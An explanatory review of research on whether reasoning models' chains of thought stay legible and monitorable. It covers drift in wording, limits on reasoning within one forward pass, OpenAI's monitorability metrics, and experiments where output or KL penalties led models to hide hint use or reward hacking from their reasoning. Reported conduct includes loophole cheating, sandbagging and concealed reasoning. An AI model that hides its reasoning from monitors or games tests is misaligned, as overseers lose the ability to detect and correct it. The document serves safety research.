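Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems too hard for people, a model that kept writing typical human reasoning would write mistaken arguments and then give correct answers, so the words would have to mean something new. That could happen, but a model could also write a correct argument in plain language that people rarely find. The measure would count this as drift even though a reader could follow it. Sullivan and Koller also say that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift practical training requires. DeepSeek's test suggests that at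 least one kind of drift can be prevented with little loss of performance.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a language reward, imitation stages, and a safety reward that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. R1's readability is therefore weak evidence of what outcome-based training does by itself.

### Jose's study of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) appeared to show that illegible reasoning was widespread and that models depended on it, but some of these conclusions have not held up.

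Jose tested ten reasoning models and four models without this kind of training on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how hard each chain of thought was to follow, with higher scores for less legible text. A 3 might mean condensed phrasing, while an 8 was close to gibberish. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often received high scores. In a chemistry problem, R1 began with a clear account of the reaction and later wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". The final answers were always legible, as was the reasoning of the six Claude models from Anthropic. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from the same base as R1, almost never wrote illegible text.

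Jose also found that chains of thought became less legible as they went on, and that harder questions led to less legible reasoning even after adjusting for length. If this held generally, monitoring would work least well on the problems where a model relied most on its reasoning.

In April 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist published a partial replication, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had used R1 through outside companies that run the model on their own servers. Nostalgebraist had noticed that some of these companies seemed to set R1 up incorrectly, which made it lapse into strings of unrelated words in its answers as well as its reasoning. The replication used Jose's code, the same 100 questions and the same grader, but a different company:

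| | Jose's original R1 run | Nostalgebraist's R1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring above 5 | many | none |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time in Jose's run and 48% in the new one. The better accuracy suggests that the original server was at fault, because a damaged copy of a model could well produce both more gibberish and more mistakes.

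Jose called the result convincing and accepted that badly configured servers had contaminated the study, leaving some of its claims without good evidence. Jose added that the grader had scored some difficult but legible reasoning too high. Sullivan and Koller, writing in October 2026, still cite the original findings as evidence of drift without mentioning this correction.

Nostalgebraist did not rerun the QwQ experiments, including those on whether illegible text is useful. Jose thinks those results are less sensitive to the choice of server but isn't confident. In one of them, Jose cut off each chain of thought where its illegibility score reached 6, gave the earlier part to another copy of QwQ and made it answer immediately. In the study's abstract, Jose reports that accuracy fell by 53%, without specifying whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. Elsewhere,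 Jose has described the result as a 36% increase in incorrect answers.

The cut removed everything after that point, including any legible reasoning that followed. A model forced to stop halfway through a clear argument would also make more mistakes. Jose repeated the test, dividing the text into pieces of 500 characters instead of about 5,000, and got similar results. That makes it less likely that the cut discarded useful text just before the gibberish began, but it does not separate the effect of losing the gibberish from that of losing the text after it. A fairer test would cut clear chains of thought at the same points, or replace only the illegible passages and let the model continue.

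Jose also had QwQ answer 100 questions 100 times each and checked whether its less legible attempts succeeded more often. They did on some questions but did worse on others, and the average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. If QwQ had found a code that worked better than ordinary language, its illegible attempts should have succeeded more often. The odd text could still have helped QwQ reach an answer within an attempt, and Jose points out that a model might rely on illegible reasoning even if clear reasoning would work better.

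### Is odd wording a form of compression?

Length penalties offer a simple explanation for strange reasoning, which is that models are learning to fit more information into each token. An informal experiment tested this by measuring entropy, the average amount of information per token, from how often each token appears:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is a token's share of the text. A model that used its vocabulary more fully and evenly would have a higher entropy. But in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chains of thought from the version trained for reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than those from a version without that training, which a prompt had told to think before answering. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had lower entropy than several other kinds of model output.

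This is weak evidence against compression. Token frequencies ignore word order, so they give only an upper bound on the information in a text. Ordinary prose also has varied adjectives and other ornament that raise its entropy without helping to solve a problem. Training might first remove the ornament, which would lower entropy, and only later compress what is left. Checking this would require a series of model checkpoints from one training run, and the experimenter could not find a public series. Qwen3's reasoning is also fairly readable, so the test provides little evidence about models with much stranger language.

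DeepSeek's later V3.2 model is a more direct case, because the company trained it with a length penalty as well as a language-consistency reward. On puzzles about the order of events with animal names, its sentences became shorter as its reasoning went on, and it began to drop verbs and the spaces after commas. It also shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations used more tokens, because each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One 92-token passage would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out.

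The abbreviations seem to imitate how people write notes, since a good code for saving tokens would not have made the text longer. Dropping verbs probably does save tokens, so the length penalty may explain some of the terseness. Even then, the model seems to have used shorthand it already knew from human text.

### Is readable English the default?

By spring 2026, these findings had become part of a public argument among researchers about what outcome-based training does to a model's language if developers don't intervene. The most important case was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. According to nostalgebraist, its reasoning on GPQA questions typically starts strange but legible and soon fills with words like "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". Sullivan and Koller reproduce similar text from GPT-5, including the complete sentence "Ear illusions."

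One side regards such text as an accident that better training would remove. Nostalgebraist, who holds a version of this view, expects legibility to depend on details of the training setup and on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. Many models from other developers, some of them more capable than o3, reason in language much closer to ordinary English, so o3's language can't be necessary for strong performance. Some of its odd passages also seem useless. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to interpret a string of words it often uses, it couldn't find a meaning and began repeating the string over and over.

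Researchers on this side also argue that much of the odd text in other models comes from human writing. V3.2 and similar models sometimes insert a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from hurried human writing. On this view, the language prior includes private notes as well as finished essays, and models are drawing on the rougher part.

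The other side does not claim that models will invent a new language. It claims that words gradually acquire new uses under outcome-based training unless something stops them, and that this is enough to mislead a monitor. OpenAI released a few of o3's chains of thought from before its safety training. They contained far fewer of the meaningless repetitions, which suggests that safety training caused most of those. But some terms had already changed their use. The model often wrote "Myself" and "Redwood", for example, in ways that an outsider would struggle to interpret. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and the model sometimes guessed that it was behind a test.)

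These researchers don't accept Claude's readable English as evidence of a safe default. Anthropic has reportedly said that it scored the reasoning of earlier Claude models directly during reinforcement learning. It stopped doing so with Claude 4.5, but it first trained the newer models to imitate the older ones' reasoning, so the effects of the earlier scoring could have carried over. Rewards on outputs can also affect reasoning. Every Claude model's reasoning may therefore have been under such pressure, and little is public about how other companies trained their models.

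Nostalgebraist objected that this position risks explaining every possible result, since its supporters can count illegible reasoning as confirmation and say that the developer must have done something to make legible reasoning readable. The objection is fair for published models. But the accident theory has the same weakness, because anyone can attribute a new case of strange text to a training flaw that outsiders can't inspect. Neither theory had predicted that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from OpenAI, would write 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

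Counting models doesn't help much, because OpenAI's later models may have learned from o3's reasoning or share its base. If so, their odd vocabulary is largely one piece of evidence. R1-Zero, the best-documented example of training without direct pressure on the content of reasoning, supports each side in part. Its reasoning became less readable, but mostly in ways that its bilingual pretraining could explain.

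Controlled training runs would be more informative. A developer could start several runs from one model whose pretraining data contained no reasoning from other AI systems, reward only correct answers, and never score the reasoning or train on edited versions of it. The runs should start without a length penalty. The developer should save versions throughout and test them all on the same correctly configured server. If words keep changing meaning in run after run, even when training is stable, drift is the default. If the reasoning stays clear until the developer raises the temperature or adds a length penalty, those choices caused the drift.

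Such an experiment would also have to test what the words mean separately from how normal they look. A grader like GPT-4o can recognize a string of unrelated words, but it may give a good score to a sentence in which "watchers" has come to mean the program that assigns the reward. Researchers could replace a suspicious word with a plain equivalent and check whether the model still reaches the same answer. They could also ask readers to predict the model's next step from each version. If the model reaches the same answer with the plain version and readers predict its next step better, the odd wording was unnecessary, whether or not it would have appeared by default.

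## The argument from necessity, 2025

Outcome-based training can change how a model words its reasoning, but it cannot remove written steps the model needs to reach the answer. This argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it has to produce a token.

### Why a long calculation has to pass through text

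A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each position, the first layer takes in the token and passes its results to the second layer, and so on up to the top, where the model computes the probabilities for the next token. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass. A layer can also use results from earlier positions, but only those from the layer below it. Inside the network, information can therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down the stack.

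The values that a model stores from earlier tokens do not remove this limit. Layer 50 can use what layer 49 computed a thousand tokens earlier, but each transfer moves the information up by one layer, so in a 100-layer model it soon reaches the top. It can return to the bottom only through a written token, which enters the first layer at the next position. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought.

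As an invented example, suppose that a model has 100 layers and uses four of them for each step of a task. It can do 25 steps in one forward pass. If the task takes 1,000 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, the model needs at least 40 passes. The first 39 have to leave their results in written tokens, and the last can give the answer. In general,

number of passes ≥ N · c / L

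where N is the number of dependent steps, c is the number of layers that each step takes, and L is the number of layers in the model.

The model could need many more than 39 tokens, because a single token holds little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can record a five-digit number. If the result after every 25 steps were a 50-digit number, the model would normally need ten tokens to write down each result, or 390 in all.

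On the other hand, a task may need fewer sequential steps than it seems to. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps. But a network can add them in pairs, add the 500 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. At four layers per round, this takes 40 layers, so the model could do it in a single pass. Someone who counted 999 additions would wrongly conclude that the model had to write something down.

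### Problems with no shortcut

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources problems require, can help rule out such shortcuts. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied what a transformer with ideal weights could compute if it wrote a given number of tokens before answering. Their results concern how the number of tokens must grow with n, the length of the question.

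Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A circuit here is a network of simple operations, such as AND, OR and majority votes, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. For longer questions the circuit can get wider but not deeper. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some fairly simple problems lie outside this class. One is tracking the state of a finite-state machine, which switches among a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. Another is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

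| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether a route exists |
| About n | The result of any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal derive these results from a general relationship. If t(n) is the number of tokens the model may write, then

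TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The middle term is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) written tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. A Turing machine can solve every problem in the set with at most roughly t(n) + log n cells of memory.

They prove the first half by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, with one token for each of the machine's steps. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of this type use the written tokens to track the machine's state and the contents of its tape, the strip of symbols that serves as its memory.

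These theorems describe what happens as questions get longer, so they don't give the number of tokens a particular 100-layer model needs for a particular question. The positive results also assume a slightly modified transformer and don't show that training would find the right weights.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach. If a model's finished chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the original, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling.

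One test task is like following five cups through a series of shuffles. Each input is a sequence of rearrangements from a set of 60, and the model has to work out their combined effect. For long sequences, the ceiling for models that don't write down intermediate results is no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models that answered without writing could handle only short sequences, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. This pattern is what we would expect from the invented example.

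Their results on ordinary mathematics are harder to interpret. When they erased the chains of thought of openly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the ceilings of these tasks. A finished chain of thought usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the steps. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part stated the answer. A large drop therefore doesn't show how many of the steps the model needed to write.

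Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated limits for real models. They count the longest sequence of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, this is at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, the result is 11,662. Making the text 1,000 times as long adds only about 200 operations, so giving a model more to read barely increases how long it can calculate without writing. The operations are things like adding or multiplying two numbers, and the measure doesn't convert them into steps of reasoning.

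*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that it has grown slowly in openly available models. However, designs with recurrent depth, which pass internal states through the same layers several times, could increase it much faster.

### Needing to write and tending to write

In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may simply tend to reason in text. In the second case, a model might write three lines of working for 12 × 4 even though it could answer immediately. Reasoning written out of tendency can still reveal misbehaviour, but they consider it less robust, because a model could lose the tendency without losing any ability.

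The paper's argument from necessity to safety also depends on the claims that the language prior makes the text understandable by default and that the most serious harms require extended reasoning. For example, a model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed would presumably have to plan. If it could not plan without writing, and wrote in ordinary language, a monitor would have a good chance of catching it.

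Korbak and colleagues describe how each part of this argument could fail. Models would have less need to reason in text if developers adopted architectures that can reason at length in internal states, or if models became able to do more reasoning before writing a token. Some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with high-stakes tasks.

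A length penalty could weaken a model's tendency to reason in text, so that it might skip steps it would otherwise have written. A model that knew someone was monitoring it might also stop writing down reasoning it could do internally. More outcome-based training, or direct or indirect pressure on the reasoning, could make the text less clear. Even on a task that requires written reasoning, a model might write only the harmless-looking parts or deliberately obscure the rest.

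The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much monitoring has worked so far because models need to reason in text, and how much because they tend to. It therefore calls for separate tests of how readable the text is, how much models can do without it, and whether changing it changes the answer.

Some experimental evidence supports the argument. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide reasoning from a monitor when they needed that reasoning for the task, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026).

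### OpenAI's measurements

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of measurements. The paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments.

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that this change affected the model's behaviour.
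- **Process:** Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that could prove a result, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property:** The monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model's computer code cheats on the tests.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as

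g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The first rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the second is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.72. If 5% of the work involved cheating, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time but would score zero. A monitor that flagged everything would also score zero, and one that guessed by coin toss would score 0.25.

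Interventions complicate the calculation, because a model that chooses the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. The researchers therefore run each question many times with and without the hint. Suppose that the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it. The hint then accounts for at least

R = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 2/3

of the hinted answers. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in only half of those answers, its true positive rate is 0.5 divided by 2/3, or 0.75. Once the monitor flags two-thirds of the answers, the rate is 1, and flagging more does not raise it further.

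The score is lenient in one respect because R is a minimum. The hint may also have influenced some answers the model would have reached without it. The score doesn't show that the monitor flagged the right two-thirds, since the experiment cannot establish what caused any single answer.

OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, though its own models did badly on a test of whether their reasoning revealed a tendency to agree with users. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. That fits the argument from necessity, since longer reasoning leaves more intermediate results in the text. But a longer text also gives a model more chances to mention things it didn't need to write.

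OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that training at this scale did not substantially harm monitorability, but warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs might still harm it.

One evaluation, which tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), had appeared to show a decline late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the decline to random noise. The researchers had sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, then kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have an effect. When an intervention has no effect, chance makes it look effective about half the time. As the model sandbagged less, these false cases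 made up more of the data, and the monitor scored poorly because it failed to detect sandbagging that had not happened.

The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. After about 600 training steps, too few questions passed for a reliable result, so the correction removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability stayed high.

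### A small model that writes more

OpenAI also tested the effect of pretraining, where the argument from necessity leads to a clearer prediction. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. It should therefore be harder to monitor than a smaller model of the same ability.

The researchers trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, making the larger models both deeper and wider. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which let them compare a small model that reasoned at length with a large model that reasoned briefly and was about as capable. The small model was generally easier to monitor.

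A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. A 100-layer model that writes 200 tokens and a 25-layer model that writes 800 tokens both pass through 20,000 layers in sequence. If each step of reasoning takes four layers, the large model can do 25 steps between tokens and the small one only six. The small model's monitor also has four times as many tokens to read.

The small model may need more total computation to match the large model's performance, or it may perform slightly worse with the same amount. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax. Writing more tokens can also take longer, which OpenAI did not include in its comparison. These drawbacks might be too great for many uses, but a developer might accept them when a hidden mistake or deception could do serious damage.

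The result is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model was a clear outlier. The researchers measured ability on subjects similar to those in training, so the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar tasks. Because the models differed in width as well as depth, the experiment doesn't show that the number of layers caused the difference.

OpenAI's evaluations do not separate necessity from tendency either. Bürger and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers did not directly measure whether models needed their chains of thought. One of the results must come partly from tendency. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitoring improved, especially for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. It improved more when the monitor could read the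 model's reasoning about the follow-up question as well as its reply. The model had already answered the original question, so it could not have needed this later reasoning to reach that answer.

### From necessary tokens to readable ones

Unlike the language prior and the KL penalty, necessity does not depend on the details of training. If a task requires more steps than a model can do in one pass, a model that does it reliably has to put something useful in the text. But that doesn't mean a person could read it.

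He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require the chain of thought to be faithful or readable. In their shuffling task, a model could record each of the 60 possible results with a different token, and the record would carry the same information whichever token it assigned to each result. The tokens in a Turing machine proof are a log of the machine's operations and need not resemble sentences.

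Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give tokens meanings people cannot decode, but they rely on the language prior to make this unlikely. The need to reason in text may reinforce the prior's effect. A model that has to calculate in text already has a language that works, and it would have to learn both to write and to read a private code before it could use one.

However, this advantage is greatest at the start of training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that training on reasoning still shaped the text less than pretraining did, but that much more reasoning training could change this. Sheffield and colleagues' depth measure would not detect a gradual shift in the meanings of the model's words, because they designed it to stay the same even if the chain of thought becomes garbled, so that developers can calculate it before they train a model.

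Even if the necessary tokens are in plain English, they may be a small part of the text. Suppose the model in the 1,000-step example writes 4,000 tokens but needs only 40 of them. Necessity then constrains only 1% of the text, and the rest could contain useful checks or a misleading account of the model's motives. A reader may not be able to tell which tokens the model relied on.

Some omissions from a model's written reasoning do no harm. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation, but it cannot fill in a missing motive so easily. In the invented example, deciding to follow a professor's hint might take ten steps, which would fit easily into one pass. The model could make that decision without writing it down and still need to write out the 1,000-step calculation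 that follows. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of necessity, according to whether the model needs text for the whole task or for the particular thing a monitor is trying to detect.

The number of necessary tokens can also fall without a change to the basic architecture. If training reduced the layers needed for each step from four to two, the 100-layer model could do 50 steps in a pass and would need only 20 passes for the whole task. If it also had 200 layers, it would need only ten passes. A decision that took 150 steps would originally have required at least six passes, but the larger, more efficient model could make it in two, with only one intermediate token for a monitor to read.

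## Experiments on indirect training pressure, late 2025 to autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when a model was penalized for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it cheated somewhat less, but a monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. Developers might avoid this by scoring only what the model produces after its reasoning. Several groups have since tested whether that is enough to keep the reasoning informative.

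### Penalties on outputs that reach the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which penalizing a model's output can change its reasoning. The first is the indirect pressure described earlier, in which a harmless-looking style learned for outputs carries over to the reasoning because the same weights produce both. The second arises because the reasoning influences the output. If a model has just written that it will look up the answer in a file, it is more likely to mention the file in its output and lose reward. Training then makes the whole attempt less likely, including the sentence in the reasoning that stated the plan. OpenAI lists a similar risk, that models may avoid lines of reasoning that can end in low-reward answers.

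Both effects are visible in the formula for the training update. As before, x is the question and z is the chain of thought. Write o for the output. Let T be the reward for completing the task and P the penalty, a negative number that depends only on o. On average, training moves the weights in the direction

E[(T + P) · ∇ log π(z | x)] + E[(T + P) · ∇ log π(o | x, z)]

where ∇ log π(z | x) is the change in the weights that would make that chain of thought more probable. P appears in the first term, so it affects the reasoning directly even though no one scored the reasoning. The second term concerns the output, but any change to the weights can also alter how the model reasons.

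The researchers tested a remedy for each effect. Reward targeting removes P from the first term, so only the task reward trains the reasoning. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the two don't share weights.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a reasoning task and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomized the correct answer, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the script. In some runs, they penalized outputs containing the word "verifier", the prompt's term for the script. In others, a judge model penalized outputs that talked about reading it. In both cases, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. Using both remedies together prevented this drop and kept the training reward high.

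In another experiment, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. For x⁴ − 2x², for example, the derivative is 4x³ − 4x, which factors into 4x(x − 1)(x + 1). The penalty applied to outputs that contained the expanded derivative, and the expanded form disappeared from the reasoning too. A reader objected that this was not concealment, since the model had stopped writing the expansion anywhere and there was no expansion for a monitor to miss. The researchers agreed, and now describe the result as a large change in how the model reasoned.

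The last experiment is closer to Young's test with the professor's hint. Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, with a hint that revealed each one. A judge model penalized outputs that mentioned the hint. Qwen3-4B kept taking its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the training reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve on ordinary training in both monitorability and task performance, but only the other two experiments support this.

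These models left out things they did not need to write down. Qwen3-4B could copy an answer from a hint without discussing the hint, so the result is compatible with the argument from necessity. But it means developers cannot protect the reasoning just by hiding it from whatever assigns the reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 finding by Hadida and colleagues that concealment learned from output supervision can carry over to unseen tasks.

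### Trying to produce unreadable reasoning

In a project that began in autumn 2025, researchers tried to make small models reason illegibly. They further trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to imitate R1, on mathematics problems, many at primary school level.

Raising the sampling temperature worked best. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied token choices, the smaller model wrote more and more stray tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy held steady or improved. When the researchers dropped the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, the stray tokens increased little or not at all.

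The formula for temperature helps explain why such a small change matters. In the earlier choice between a sensible token and a nonsensical one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the program picks the nonsensical token about once in 1,200 times at a temperature of 1.3, and about once in 465 at 1.5. A 500-token solution would then contain at least one such token about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, 34% at 1.3 and 66% at 1.5. When most correct solutions contain some nonsense, training that rewards those solutions almost inevitably reinforces the nonsense too.

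In a longer run on about 64,000 problems, a model trained at a temperature of 1.5 without the bonus also learned to write some nonsense. It kept doing so when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1, which showed that training had changed the model's own probabilities. But the nonsense appeared between passages of clear calculation, and the model did not seem to use it. Several of the same stray tokens appeared in separate runs, whereas Sullivan and Koller had found different wording in different runs. The starting model may therefore already have favoured these tokens.

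The researchers also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that it rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model. The model often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of punctuation marks or random tokens. This padding earned the reward without disturbing the calculation or requiring the private code that the reward could have encouraged. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained this way often remained fully legible, presumably because they rarely sampled anything odd enough to reinforce.

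Length budgets did not produce a useful shorthand either. The researchers told the 7-billion-parameter model how many tokens to use and penalized it for missing the target. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, it learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When they reduced the budget gradually, the model got down to about 180 tokens, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Its reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally legible.

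Requiring too much text may be riskier than requiring too little. One researcher trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions that were too hard for it, and its reasoning kept getting shorter. A penalty for departing from a target length stopped this. The reasoning looked normal with a target of around 600 tokens, became strange at 1,000, and was complete nonsense at about 1,600. The researcher did not keep the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it is plausible because a model that must write more than it can use gains nothing by making the extra text meaningful.

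None of these runs produced illegible text that the model clearly needed. This is mildly reassuring about length penalties, but the models were small and most of the problems were easy. A larger model might compress its reasoning without losing as much accuracy, and with longer training a model might learn to use the stray tokens.

### How a KL penalty can make reasoning less faithful

The KL penalty should make stray tokens less common, but in June 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that the penalty can also make a model's reasoning less faithful.

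The researchers trained models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. Three loopholes let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway, a behaviour called reward hacking. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning matched the output. If a model reasoned about solving the problem and then submitted a cheat, its reasoning counted as unfaithful.

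Olmo-3-32b learned to cheat both with and without a KL penalty, but its reasoning mentioned the cheating only when there was no penalty. UK AISI repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-32b once with the penalty and once without. Its reasoning was unfaithful nearly 100% of the time with the penalty and about 70% of the time without it, so the penalty can't be the only cause of unfaithful reasoning. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had given it a strong habit of writing as though it were solving them.

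A made-up example shows how the penalty could have this effect. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a problem, the reference model writes about a loophole once and then uses it. In the other 999 attempts it reasons about the problem properly, but in ten of them it still submits a cheat. All 11 cheats pass the tests and get the same reward. By the formula for the odds, the best model under a KL penalty still produces ten silent cheats for every open one.

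Idealized training without a penalty would keep the same ratio, so the difference between the runs must come from how real training proceeds. Early on, an attempt that discusses the loophole is much more likely to pass the tests than one that doesn't, so training reinforces the discussion. Later, the model may cheat whether or not it discusses the loophole, and the discussion no longer increases its reward. The discussion can remain as a habit if there is no penalty, but a penalty discourages sentences that the reference model rarely writes, and the model can drop them without losing reward.

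The outcome would be different if the model had to work out the cheat in text. Suppose the reference model cheats silently only once in 100,000 attempts. Open cheating would then be 100 times as common, and the penalty would help keep it more common. UK AISI therefore tested whether models could find loopholes in several existing sets of tasks without writing any reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always could.

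The researchers think it more likely that the KL penalty suppressed sentences about cheating than that the models simply memorized the three loopholes, which worked on every problem. Olmo could also have memorized them without the penalty, but its reasoning in those runs was faithful. Suppression would also fit another result: the reasoning stayed much closer to the reference model in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithfulness.

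If that is right, applying the penalty only to the final code should help. The invented example suggests that it should even favour open cheating, because the reference model is far more likely to cheat after writing about the loophole. In the experiment, this change roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%. Some of the unfaithful reasoning must therefore have another cause, such as Qwen's habit of writing honest-looking solutions even without a penalty.

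Another remedy deducted 0.5 from the reward when the judge found the reasoning unfaithful, while a successful cheat earned 4. This made nearly all the reasoning faithful, but the same judge assigned the deduction and measured the result, so the model might partly have learned what that judge accepts. UK AISI is unsure whether such training is safe. As a side effect, models that cheated with fully faithful reasoning behaved badly about three times as often on separate tests of misalignment. Writing openly about cheating may lead a model to generalize to other bad behavior, in which case the models that are easiest to monitor could also behave worse.

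### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many published training recipes no longer use a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, removes it from GRPO on the grounds that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training and so doesn't need the restriction. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero and says that models diverge substantially with or without the penalty. *FIPO* (2026) uses the DAPO recipe as its main baseline.

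These arguments concern performance and stability, not whether people can read the result. DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on AIME, compared with 30% for the researchers' basic version of GRPO. But when they added their techniques one at a time to measure each one's effect, they did not test removing the penalty as a separate step. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model without the penalty may drift into incoherent text.

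DAPO still limits how far a token's probability can rise in one round of updates, though it raises the usual limit from 20% to 28% so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. The 28% limit is much tighter than the one DeepSeek used in the first stage of R1's training. But it applies to each round, not to the total increase, so a token whose probability rose by 28% in each of 20 rounds would end up about 140 times as probable.

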